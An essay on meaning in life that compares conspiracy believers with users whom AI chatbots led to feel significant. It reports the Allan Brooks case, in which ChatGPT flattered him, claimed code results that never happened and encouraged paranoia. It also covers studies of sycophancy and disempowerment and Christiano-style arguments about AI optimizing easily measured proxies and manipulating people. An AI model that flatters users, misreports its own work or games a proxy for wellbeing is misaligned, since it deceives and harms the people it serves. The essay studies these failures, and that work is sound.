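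One way to tell whether a believer really wants to protect children is to ask how she would react to proof that they were never in danger. If she cares mainly about the children, she should be relieved, even if she regrets the years she lost. If she feels only anger or loss, the theory was probably giving her something else, such as friends or a sense of importance. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2024), a reporter who studied QAnon families said that for many followers the truth is "almost beside the point". In the successful recoveries she had seen, the first step was helping the person find purpose elsewhere, perhaps in a job, a hobby or volunteering.

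Errors of fact matter on more theories of meaning than errors of value do. The copyist's error of value counts against him only if meaning requires more than his own attitudes, but many subjectivists can agree that Welch failed. If meaning comes from reaching one's goals, he fell short, because his goal was to rescue children, not to feel like a rescuer, and he rescued no one. On Parmer's theory, an activity adds meaning only if doing it well benefits what the person cares about, and Welch's search of the pizzeria benefited no child. The facts are irrelevant only on views like Hauskeller's, where meaning depends entirely on how people experience their lives.

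### The believer and the honest scientist

Being wrong doesn't always make work worthless. Suppose Nora spends ten years trying to expose a child-trafficking ring that doesn't exist, while a scientist spends ten years testing whether a certain virus causes a childhood cancer and finds it doesn't. Both care about children and work hard, and neither has directly saved a child. Most people would still find the scientist's work more meaningful. Wolf makes a similar judgment about her example of a scientist who fails to find a protein.

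The main reason is that the scientist's work could be worthwhile even if her hypothesis was false, as long as the hypothesis was worth testing. It was, and other researchers now know to look elsewhere. Nora's work, by contrast, can protect children only if the ring exists. If it doesn't, she has spent ten years accusing innocent people and perhaps distracting others from real abuse.

The difference between Nora and the scientist is whether each tests her idea and what she does if it fails, not her profession. Nora's work would have been much more like the scientist's if she had investigated her suspicion, found nothing and told everyone so, and the scientist would have been more like Nora if she had ignored her own results and spent the decade campaigning against the virus. The same distinction applies to people whom a chatbot has convinced that they have made a great discovery.

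Acting on a reasonable but false belief may be enough to make a single act meaningful, but it doesn't seem to be enough for a whole life's work. A firefighter might search a burning house because a neighbor honestly but wrongly tells her that a child is inside. She can be proud of her courage, and Wolf could say of her, as she does of Stauffenberg, that failure doesn't take this away. The kind healer in Smuts's example did terrible harm with leeches, though she may have followed the best medical opinion of her time. We wouldn't blame her, but if she learned the truth, she would have good reason to think her work had lacked much of the meaning she saw in it.

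Meaning does not always require true beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks that a secret group is poisoning her town's water. She tests it every week and finds lead from old pipes. There was no plot, but the town's children are healthier because of her. She was aiming for clean water, so even Kauppinen, who doesn't count accidental benefits, could find meaning in her work. Similarly, a nun who feeds the hungry because she believes God commands it does something worthwhile whether or not God exists.

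A project's meaning depends on whether the particular beliefs that connect the work to its good result are true. The woman's work depended on the water being contaminated, but not on there being a villain. Nora's depended on there being both victims and criminals. On theories that require success, a project loses most of its meaning if one of these beliefs is false. Wolf might say that more of the meaning remains, depending on what else the person achieved and which virtues she showed.

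### What an outsider can check

Some conspiracy theories are true. Denovan and colleagues mention Watergate, in which the Nixon administration conspired to obstruct justice, and MKUltra, a secret CIA program of mind-control experiments on people who had not consented. Someone who spent years investigating MKUltra might have felt the same excitement as Nora and given the same answers on the MLQ. They could have learned which of them was right from documents and witnesses, but not from their feelings.

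People can often check factual premises without agreeing about values. Wolf and Frankfurt disagree about whether a meaningful life needs objective worth, but if they searched the pizzeria together, they would agree that it contained no captive children. They could not use a search like this to settle whether riding horses is worthwhile.

A researcher could ask a person what she is trying to achieve and what would have to be true for her work to achieve it, then check these premises without relying on her word. For the clerk who loves his timesheets, the researcher would trace one and find that it is shredded. For Nora, the researcher would look for victims, court records and the original sources of her claims. One of the people Matthias and colleagues interviewed made a similar check, reading the sources that conspiracy theorists cited and finding that the theorists had quoted them selectively.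 Another began to doubt when a debunker asked which claim about the September 11 attacks was the most convincing and then tried to answer that claim.

Some claims are easier to check than others. Anyone can search a building, but no search can rule out a secret ring somewhere in the world, and a believer can treat the lack of evidence as proof of a cover-up. The researcher may only be able to conclude that the ring very probably doesn't exist. Nora may reject this conclusion because she distrusts the police, journalists and universities. Officials do sometimes lie, so she is entitled to ask for the evidence, but her refusal to accept it wouldn't make the conclusion wrong. Other premises are uncertain for everyone, such as a scientific hypothesis that will take thirty years to test.

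These difficulties are practical, and historians, courts and scientists often deal with similar ones. So at least one part of what objective theories require is measurable in principle, though hard to measure. Whether the aim itself is worthwhile is a separate question. A fact-checker could show that Nora and the clerk are mistaken, but would find no error in the copyist's belief that he spends his days copying out *War and Peace*.

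## AI chatbots that make users feel significant

By 2025, conversations with a chatbot were giving some people a story, a mission and admirers, which conspiracy believers usually find in a community. The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, who spent about three weeks in May 2025 believing he had made a mathematical discovery that could change the world.

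### Three weeks in May

Brooks was 47 and divorced, with three sons and no history of mental illness. He had used ChatGPT for years, for recipes, emails and advice during his divorce, and had come to trust it. He later gave the New York Times the whole conversation, in which he wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT produced more than a million. DT Next also published the newspaper's report, as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) adds the dates of many messages and follows Brooks into the next year.

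On May 6, Brooks watched a video about pi with his youngest son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He then suggested that numbers might change over time. After only 36 messages, ChatGPT was comparing him with the most advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy. By midnight he was asking whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him "not even remotely crazy". When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either.

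ChatGPT then produced apparent evidence for the theory, which it named "chronoarithmics". It wrote programs to test the theory on codes, and when they made little progress, it reported successes that had never happened, including breaking the encryption that protects payments around the world. Brooks had no training in computer science, so he couldn't tell that the results were false. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the formulas for the New York Times, said that technical terms in them were blurred with informal meanings of the same words. If encryption no longer worked, banks and governments were in danger, so Brooks sent warnings drafted by ChatGPT to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and many cryptographers. Only one person engaged with him. ChatGPT attributed the silence to the seriousness of his findings and warned that a security agency was probably watching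 him.

Unlike Nora, who spent ten years pursuing an imaginary trafficking ring, Brooks kept testing his belief. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, but ChatGPT was the source of the claims he wanted to check. His friends were excited too, and one admitted to being a little jealous. His older brother thought Brooks had delusions of grandeur. When Brooks told ChatGPT this, it replied with a long message explaining why he didn't.

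Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, finally corrected him. Milton reports that Brooks had tried it once before, but its answer was only that he would be a modern-day Einstein *if* the theory worked. On May 24 he framed the discovery more neutrally, as a hypothetical, and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He copied the two chatbots' answers back and forth for half an hour, until ChatGPT's replies conceded that the results were false.

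Gemini seems to have helped Brooks because he asked it a neutral question in a fresh conversation, not simply because it was the better judge. When the New York Times gave excerpts of his ChatGPT conversation to versions of Gemini and Anthropic's chatbot Claude, both continued it much as ChatGPT had, confirming his supposed breakthroughs.

"I'm just a fool with dreams and a phone," he wrote to ChatGPT. He called the moment of realization "totally devastating". He could also have felt relieved that the world's encryption was safe. He mostly described loss and betrayal, which suggests that being important mattered a great deal to him, although anyone might feel betrayed after such an experience.

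Nobody asked Brooks to fill in a meaning questionnaire that May. He might have scored high for sense of purpose, because he felt special and had an urgent mission. But he was also crying, barely eating and looking out for a black van, so his life as a whole may not have felt more meaningful.

Brooks later helped run the Human Line Project, a support group for people with similar experiences. He left his job at the end of 2025 to work there full time, and in January 2026 he was overseeing more than 200 people. He also sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleging that it designed the chatbot to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". According to Milton, Brooks felt as though he were rescuing survivors from a burning building. His sense of mission may have been just as strong in May, but now outsiders can find the people he is trying to help.

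### Prophets and chosen ones

Other users have come to believe they have a spiritual mission. Milton describes Tom Millar, a former correctional officer with post-traumatic stress disorder, who came to think he was a visionary physicist and applied to be pope. One woman joined the support group after her husband left her, convinced that God had chosen him. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a user who said that after an hour ChatGPT "began insisting that I am a divine messenger from God".

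Brief reports like these are hard to check, but Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations themselves in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected chats from 19 people who reported psychological harm, 391,562 messages in total. One of these users tried to create a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite several religions.

Moore and colleagues defined 28 categories of message and had an AI model label every message. On a sample, the model's labels matched those of most human raters 78% of the time. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of its messages. In one reply, it predicted that an idea would become "multibillion-dollar IP".

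Conversations also tended to continue longer after these messages. The praise may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have received more of it. All 19 cases involved harm, and most of the chats were with one model, GPT-4o, so the figures don't show how often chatbots call people significant in ordinary use.

### Why chatbots flatter

Researchers call excessive agreement and praise "sycophancy". A common explanation starts with how developers train chatbots, as outlined in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Developers first train a model to predict text. They then collect people's judgments about which answers are better, train a second model to predict those judgments, and adjust the first model to produce answers the second scores highly.

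Suppose raters see two replies to Brooks's remark about four dimensions. One calls it insightful, and the other points out that physicists have used four-dimensional mathematics for over a century. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer the compliment, the second model learns to score compliments higher, and the chatbot learns to compliment everyone. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if raters prefer flattery only somewhat more often than not.

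OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its best-known failure, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that users complained. It withdrew the update within days. According to *AI chatbots tell users what they want to hear, and that's problematic*, the company said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Brooks began asking about pi roughly a week later, so restoring an earlier version had not solved the problem.

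Training for approval may not be the main cause of sycophancy, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at successive stages of training. Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers before they train it on people's preferences. By the end of the imitation stage, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

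Large commercial models may differ from these small ones, and OpenAI did blame feedback for its own update. Approval can also influence a chatbot indirectly, if the people or models that write the example answers are trying to please. But if Yang and colleagues are right, developers who stopped training on approval would still have to remove flattery from their example answers.

Developers may also want people to keep coming back. OpenAI's safety research lead, Andrea Vallone, told the New York Times that the company optimizes ChatGPT for people returning regularly ("retention"), not for hours of use. Approval and retention differ from reported meaning, and there is no public sign that anyone has trained a chatbot to raise people's scores on a meaning questionnaire. Brooks's feeling of significance was therefore apparently a side effect of training for other things.

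### Measuring flattery in current models

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, measured the flattery in one of Brooks's conversations, which had more than 200 messages. He used tools that, according to Futurism, OpenAI had developed in research with MIT. About 86% of ChatGPT's messages showed unwavering agreement, and 91% told Brooks that he was unique.

Broader tests also find a good deal of sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*). Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes one of the tests, which used 2,000 online forum posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by other readers. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

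In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 102 models from 17 companies the same 60 messages from people leaning toward one side of a decision. The average model was about as sycophantic as the one in their main experiment, which gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no trend toward more sycophancy in newer models.

These figures depend on how researchers word the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites one study in which rephrasing a user's assertion as a question changed the results substantially, and another in which asking only "are you sure?" made models change their answers 46% of the time. Brooks asked ChatGPT a similar question more than 50 times, and it kept assuring him the discovery was real.

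The difference may be that a short test contains few signs of what the user wants to hear, whereas Brooks's conversation contained many signs that he hoped the discovery was real. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, compares chatbots to improv actors, who build on the scene so far. If she is right, a model could give in to a user's doubts in a short test and still reinforce a user's false belief in a long conversation.

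### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how common such exchanges are in ordinary use. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models sort the conversations. A small model removed irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and a larger model rated the rest for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

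| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | The AI supports questionable beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Distorted value judgments | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI |
| Distorted actions | The user regularly hands over some important decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

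More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the ratings people gave to the same set of conversations. That is good agreement, but moderate cases could still be rated as severe, or severe cases as moderate.

Severe cases were rare. Brooks's conversation would belong in the first row of the table, and severe potential of that kind appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 severe cases daily. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases and all three kinds of potential, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for those about software development.

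In the cases that might distort users' beliefs, Claude mostly agreed with what users already thought and seldom made things up. Some users said they were prophets, shamans or God, and received answers such as "CONFIRMED" and "YOU ARE". They then made further claims and asked for those to be confirmed too.

These rates are per conversation, so someone who has a thousand conversations a year has many chances to have a bad one. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it would miss a belief that grew over several weeks of chats. It would also miss regret that a user never mentioned to Claude.

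Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and in those where users had apparently come to believe something false. It was lower than average when users had acted against their own values, often because they regretted it. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and later felt that "it wasn't me". Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but users who have been misled may rate a conversation highly because they don't know they were misled.

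Only some users give ratings, and they may not be typical. Training on approval also doesn't necessarily reproduce every preference that users show. Anthropic tested one of its preference models, trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers the model scored highest did not make disempowering replies much more or less common.

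The study's standard for value judgments is subjective. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, and they count a judgment as distorted if it doesn't reflect the user's own values. By this standard, the man who copies out *War and Peace* is not disempowered if he knows what he is doing and values it. The method could detect Brooks's factual error, but it isn't designed to detect errors about what is objectively worth doing.

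### What flattery does to judgment

Cheng and colleagues ran experiments to test whether flattery changes what people think. In the 2025 version of their paper, the largest experiment using real conflicts had 800 people discuss a dispute from their own lives with either a chatbot that flattered them or one that didn't. After eight rounds, those who were flattered rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

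The differences were larger, about 2 and 1.5 points, when another 804 people read about invented disputes. In both experiments, people rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The flattering chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain why people became less willing to apologize.

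These experiments don't show whether flattering advice is worse than no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann tested that with 1,500 people, who each made ten decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to share. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then some talked to a typical chatbot, some to a more sycophantic version, and others didn't talk to one.

The typical chatbot argued mostly for what people were already inclined to do, but it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the reverse. The chatbot seems to have given people useful information along with the agreement, and people who expect flattery may discount it. The more sycophantic version brought choices together less, but it didn't drive them apart compared with no chatbot.

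People also found that version less useful and enjoyable, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred flattery. The two results are compatible if people like validation only up to a point. People may also discount flattery about an investment more easily than flattery about how they treated a friend. Neither experiment involved anything like 300 hours of conversation about the user's own genius.

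Ordinary chatbots may also do little to change political views. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study of four highly polarized issues in which standard models did not change people's attitudes, but models modified to be more or less sycophantic sometimes did.

Brooks's case was different because ChatGPT developed an idea that he had only just suggested and hoped was true, whereas many people already have firm views on polarized issues. A chatbot might have little effect on long-held political views but still be good at strengthening a new belief that someone wants to hold.

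### Companions, work and reported meaning

Feeling right, trusting a chatbot and believing a false theory are all different from finding one's life meaningful. AI companions, which people use for friendship or romance, might affect felt meaning more directly. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026), participants talked to a companion on the app Replika for 15 minutes. They filled in the MLQ's presence subscale only before the conversation, so the study can't show whether the conversation changed their scores.

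In the study, people who thought AI could do things like plan and remember tended to see more potential for an inspiring or fulfilling connection with the AI companion, but only if they already found their lives highly meaningful. This doesn't fit the idea that companions mainly appeal to people whose lives feel empty. But a 15-minute conversation at a fair is weak evidence about the effects of confiding in a companion every night for a year.

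Banks and Li cite research suggesting that social AI can increase happiness and meaning in life, and that companions can ease or worsen loneliness. Moore and colleagues, who study harm from chatbots, also cite a randomized trial in which a chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders compared with a waiting list. As in the psilocybin trial, a depressed person who recovers may also see her life more accurately.

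Research on AI at work has mostly measured which tasks people find meaningful, or what they expect from AI. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 202 American workers rated tasks from their occupations. They associated the tasks AI is most likely to affect with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the tasks it is less likely to affect with relationships and emotional awareness. AI could therefore take over some of the work people most enjoy, although it could also help them do that work better.

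*AI in the Workplace* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) reports interviews from early 2024 with 24 people about how AI might affect their jobs. Those in information technology and healthcare expected better working hours but lower social standing, because others would assume AI did most of their work. Waiters and other service workers expected their standing to rise, because working with AI would seem impressive. These are predictions from a small group, made before AI could do many of the things it can do now.

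Ghosh and colleagues also cite experiments that measured meaning more directly. People found work more meaningful when they saw an AI as a teammate and less meaningful when they saw it as a superior. They also found working with other people more meaningful than working with an AI, whatever the task.

Neither result shows whether the work became more or less worthwhile. Suppose a programmer who maintains hospital software used to enjoy solving difficult problems, and now spends her days checking an AI's solutions. The software might be safer for patients even though her job feels emptier and she reports less meaning. Her case is the reverse of Brooks's, who felt more significant without doing anything more worthwhile. On a purely objective theory, her work might now add more meaning to her life, as long as she is still responsible for the improvement. On Wolf's theory, the patients' safety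 can't replace the fulfillment she has lost.

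## What an AI optimizing reported meaning would do

Nobody seems to have trained ChatGPT to make Allan Brooks feel significant. But a company or a health service could train an AI system to raise people's scores on a meaning questionnaire, perhaps with good intentions, since people who report more meaning tend to be healthier. There is a simple argument that this could go badly:

1. The score depends on how meaningful people's lives feel, not on whether anything they do is worthwhile.
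2. It sometimes takes less effort to produce the feeling directly than to help people do something worthwhile that would also produce it.
3. A system that optimizes the score strongly enough will take the cheaper route wherever it finds one.
4. So it will move people's time and effort from worthwhile activities to whatever produces the feeling most cheaply.
5. A meaningful life requires worthwhile activity.
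6. So people's lives could come to feel more meaningful while becoming less meaningful.

The first three steps are claims about questionnaires, psychology and AI. Subjectivists reject the fifth step, so they could accept the first four and still welcome the result.

### Getting what you measure

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) makes a more general version of this argument. If a goal is easy to measure over a short time, a machine learning system can pursue it by trial and error. To get Bob to vote for Alice, it can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use this method to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows which attempts helped. Christiano expects machine learning to make easily measured goals much easier to reach than goals that are hard to measure. One of his examples contrasts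 improving people's reported life satisfaction with helping them live good lives.

Reported meaning is as easy to measure as reported satisfaction. An AI could talk to a million people in a thousand different ways and keep the approaches that raised their scores a week later. It would have no similar record of whether their lives had become more worthwhile.

Christiano also imagines investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to affect the world. Eventually, the advisers around them manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact. These investors would probably score high on felt meaning, but they would be wrong about their impact, like the clerk with the shredded timesheets.

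According to Christiano, people could deal with such problems for a while by improving their measures and banning the worst abuses. But as society became more complex, they would need AI to help with this too, and they would have to judge that AI by something easy to measure. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Christiano was describing a possible failure, and he wrote in the comments below the post that he thought people would more likely avoid catastrophe.

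### Ten units of effort

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a nurse has ten units of effort to spend, and an AI system influences how she spends them. She puts *x* units into worthwhile activity, such as looking after patients, and *y* units into things that only produce a feeling of meaning, such as long conversations with a chatbot about how special she is. Her score is 2√*x* + 4√*y*. The square roots mean that each further unit adds less than the one before. The 4, compared with the 2, means that effort put into the feeling alone produces twice as much of it as the same effort put into worthwhile activity.

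If she puts all ten units into worthwhile activity, she scores 2√10, or about 6.3. The system maximizes her score by shifting effort until a little more of either activity would add the same amount. This happens when 1/√*x* = 2/√*y*, so *y* is four times *x*. Her score therefore peaks at about 14.1, when *x* = 2 and *y* = 8.

| Worthwhile activity (*x*) | Direct production of feeling (*y*) | Score | Part of the score due to worthwhile activity |
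|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 9 | 1 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 12.9 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 8 | 14.1 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 10 | 12.6 | 0 |

If meaning is felt fulfillment, the score measures it, and the nurse's life has become more than twice as meaningful. On a hybrid theory, only fulfillment from worthwhile things counts, so the last column is a better guide, and the meaning in her life has fallen by more than half. On a purely objective theory, the first column matters, and she has lost 80% of what made her life meaningful. (Wolf would object to putting numbers on lives.) Some subjectivists would also be unhappy with the result, because if the nurse's highest goal is to care for her patients, she is now doing a fifth as much toward it, however good she feels.

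Worthwhile activity still contributes to the score here, so it doesn't fall to its minimum the way an omitted feature does in Neth's model. But it can still fall below the nurse's two units. If the system finds better ways to produce feelings, so that the 4 becomes a 6, the best split leaves one unit of worthwhile activity and the score rises to 20.

How much the nurse loses also depends on where she starts. Someone who had been putting only one unit into worthwhile activity, and wasting the rest, would end up putting in two. And if AI saved the nurse so much work that she had 50 units to spend, the split with the highest reported meaning would give ten to her patients, as before, and 40 to the chatbot. Her patients would be no worse off, although she could have done much more for them.

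The result is worse if the easy source of felt meaning is harmful. Suppose that instead of talking to a chatbot, she joins a campaign to expose an imaginary crime ring, and each unit of effort does half a unit of harm to innocent people. Her net contribution is then 2 − 4 = −2, but her score is still 14.1. If harm creates anti-meaning, the meaning of her life is below zero, like that of Frank, who found a purpose in the SS.

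A ceiling on the scale also changes the calculation. If the questionnaire can't record more than 10, the nurse gets the top score with either nine units of worthwhile activity and one of direct production, or two and eight, so a system that optimizes only the score has no reason to prefer either mix. If its designers also tell it to save effort, it will choose one unit of worthwhile activity and four of direct production, which reach 10 with half the effort. The nurse could use the five units she saves on her patients, but the target gives her no incentive to do so.

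### Do people want the real thing?

People want their lives to *be* meaningful as well as feel meaningful, as Wolf argues and the Lego experiment suggests. If an AI system openly offered to make the nurse feel important while she did less for her patients, she might well refuse.

But this wish protects people only if they can tell when someone is fooling them. The Lego builders worked longer when the pointlessness was less obvious, and Brooks's repeated reality checks failed for weeks. If people give high scores only when they believe they are doing something worthwhile, the easiest way for a system to optimize their scores may be to make them believe it.

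Some people might also accept the open offer. In his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a future in which technology can supply almost any experience. In an interview about the book, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he says that people who look down on a life of pure pleasure might easily change their minds if they could sample it. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that such a society could produce feelings of meaning as well as pleasure, since people already describe drug trips as the most meaningful experiences of their lives. The reviewer worries that people would feel their lives were full of meaning and be "objectively wrong".

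Bostrom wants to add more than feeling, and suggests that people could take pleasure in contemplating beauty, truth or goodness. It isn't obvious which column of the table this belongs in. Suppose one woman spends her days reading Shakespeare with ever greater understanding, and another has the same feelings because a device stimulates her brain while she looks at a blank wall. The first is responding to something good, even if she produces nothing, while the second isn't responding to anything. A questionnaire about felt meaning would give them the same score.

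### Can feeling and worth come apart?

Arpaly and Haidt would say the illustration makes feelings of fulfillment seem easier to produce than they are. If lasting fulfillment requires friends, skill and appreciation, the effect of a chatbot's compliments may soon wear off.

Suppose direct production can't create a feeling of meaning and can only strengthen the feeling people get from worthwhile activity. If each unit strengthens it by 10%, the score becomes 2√*x* × (1 + 0.1*y*). The best split is now about 6.7 units of worthwhile activity and 3.3 of direct production, which raises the score only from 6.3 to 6.9. Even if direct production were far more powerful, the best split would never reduce worthwhile activity below a third of the total. Tying the feeling closely to worthwhile activity therefore limits how much of that activity is lost, but may not prevent the loss.

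Activities that aren't worthwhile can also provide friends, skill and appreciation. A violent movement can offer all three to the person who edits its videos. A system that learned how groups create a sense of significance might produce lasting feelings of meaning without doing anyone any good.

Producing a feeling directly can also be good. The angel in *It's a Wonderful Life* raised George Bailey's sense of meaning in one night without changing anything George had done. An AI system could do the same for a discouraged nurse by showing her how her former patients are doing. On a hybrid theory, this might even add meaning to her life, because she would find fulfillment in work that deserves it. The same reassurance would mislead someone whose work had helped nobody, although both people's reported meaning might rise equally.

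### How hard the system pushes

A score can be a good guide under light optimization but become a bad one under heavy optimization. In the table, moving the first unit of effort to direct production raises the score from 6.3 to 10.0 and reduces worthwhile activity by one unit. Moving another seven units raises the score by only 4.1 more. A nurse probably doesn't lose much by spending a little time each week on something that makes her feel appreciated.

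Most current uses of reported meaning seem safe because they involve little optimization. If a city runs two youth programs and asks which one leaves teenagers with a greater sense of purpose, it is choosing between two programs that people designed for other reasons, not searching through millions of ways to change the answer. *Culture in the Code* (2026) argues that imprecise proxies are only part of the problem, because optimization itself separates a measure from the value it was meant to serve.

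*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* takes Christiano to mean that AI will optimize easily measured goals well past the point where they match what people want, and questions whether this is likely enough to worry about. In a comment on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman argues that a halfway state would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo manipulation, such as social media feeds that maximize clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, he argues, they would soon lose nearly all control over the future.

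Shulman may be right about manipulation that people resent. Many users complain about addictive feeds, so there is demand for something better. But people who feel that their lives have never been so meaningful are less likely to ask for help. It may take an outsider, like Brooks's brother, to notice that something is wrong, and if everyone used the same system, there would be fewer outsiders.

### When AI makes people replaceable

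People could also lose meaning without any AI system trying to influence how they feel. In *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics*, Nyholm and Rüther (2023) imagine someone whose apps choose his breakfast, suggest sending flowers to his partner and write a message to go with them. At work, he monitors robots and approves a computer's recommendations. He sees his partner only when a program predicts they will both be in the right mood. Everything may go well, but Nyholm and Rüther ask whether such a life deserves pride or admiration.

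They call the problem a "meaningfulness gap", which arises if AI takes over tasks that made people's lives meaningful and people find nothing equally meaningful to do instead. They also describe the opposite possibility, in which AI takes over pointless tasks and gives people time for better ones. The clerk would lose nothing if a machine filled in his timesheets, and might gain a great deal by spending the time coaching a children's team.

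Nyholm and Rüther summarize an account that Nyholm developed with the philosopher John Danaher of what people stand to lose at work. On this account, an achievement deserves praise when its result is valuable and the person plays an important part in causing it and willingly makes an effort. Someone who merely supervises an AI system or follows its instructions may play only a small part in the result and make little effort, even if the result is better than before. Nyholm, Jilles Smids and Hannah Berkers also describe threats to meaningful work, but they are more hopeful. They point out that working with AI can require new skills and help people pursue valuable goals.

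Mathematicians already face this problem. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Suppose a mathematician named Ines has spent ten years on it. She can no longer be the first to prove it, though she may understand the new proof better than almost anyone and be able to explain it to others.

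*The Meaningfulness Gap in AI Ethics* (Rüther, 2025, Blog of the APA) recommends judging such losses by asking which task AI has taken over, what kind of value has been lost, how far the change extends, and how serious it is compared with the benefits. A subjectivist would ask whether Ines still finds mathematics absorbing, and an objectivist would ask whether she still contributes to knowledge. Other people's gains also matter, because everyone can now use the theorem.

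Now suppose Ines spends a year proving another theorem, which an AI system would have proved in an afternoon if she had never existed. On Smuts's theory, her proof adds as much meaning to her life as it would have before AI, because she caused it. On Bramble's theory, it adds little or nothing, because the world would have had the theorem anyway. Kauppinen would probably say it adds less than it once would have, because she is now easier to replace.

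AI makes Bramble's theory more discouraging. Doing a job usually frees another person to do something else. But if running one more copy of an AI system costs almost nothing, a person who does the job frees up hardly anything. On his theory, AI could reduce the meaning in many people's lives even if they kept working just as hard and feeling just as fulfilled. If Smuts is right, people who keep doing the work would not lose any meaning.

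### What only a person can do

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* considers the extreme case of replaceability, a world in which machines can do everything better than people can. According to Matthew Hammerton's review (2024), Bostrom accepts that people there could no longer produce value by orienting themselves toward the good, which Metz's theory of meaning requires. But he asks why loving and appreciating what is good isn't enough, and develops a theory of meaning on which it can be. He also suggests that great beauty and pleasure might make up for any loss of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend his theory against its rivals or explain how to weigh pleasure against meaning.

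Some purposes might survive even in that world. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom points out that if you care about a friend, and your friend wants you to do something yourself, no machine can do it for you. His host, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding speech, which might disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, however good it was. Astral Codex Ten finds it gimmicky for one person to pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, just to give the climber a purpose. But a sick father who wants his daughter beside him, rather than a machine, hasn't invented that wish to give her a purpose. Her visits make a difference even on Bramble's theory.

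This source of meaning could shrink too. A friend told Greenberg that she still preferred discussing her problems with him rather than with an AI system, but that this wasn't true of all her friends. If the father came to prefer spending time with the machine, his daughter would lose one way of helping him.

Danaher suggests that people could find meaning in elaborate games, which have trivial goals but still demand skill. Wolf might agree about some games, as she does about basketball, whose players know that getting a ball through a hoop doesn't matter in itself. A system that optimized reported meaning might get higher scores by giving people pretend jobs and telling them that lives depended on the results, even though the game players might have more worthwhile lives.

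### Repairing the target

One fix would be to forbid a system from raising scores by giving people false beliefs. This would have stopped ChatGPT from telling Brooks that he had broken the world's encryption, and it would protect the clerk. It would do nothing for the man who copies out *War and Peace*, because he has no false beliefs about what he is doing, except perhaps about its worth. A system could also mislead people with true statements, for example by telling a careless nurse about every patient who recovered and never mentioning the ones she neglected. And some facts aren't known yet, such as whether a line of research will lead anywhere.

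Another repair is to ask people about their lives only after they have learned the relevant facts, considered some alternatives and had time to think. The copyist might then realize that he would rather teach literature. But the original problem can return if an AI system chooses the facts and alternatives. Christiano contrasts persuading people with helping them figure out what is true. It is easy to measure whether the copyist changed his mind, but much harder to measure whether he reasoned well.

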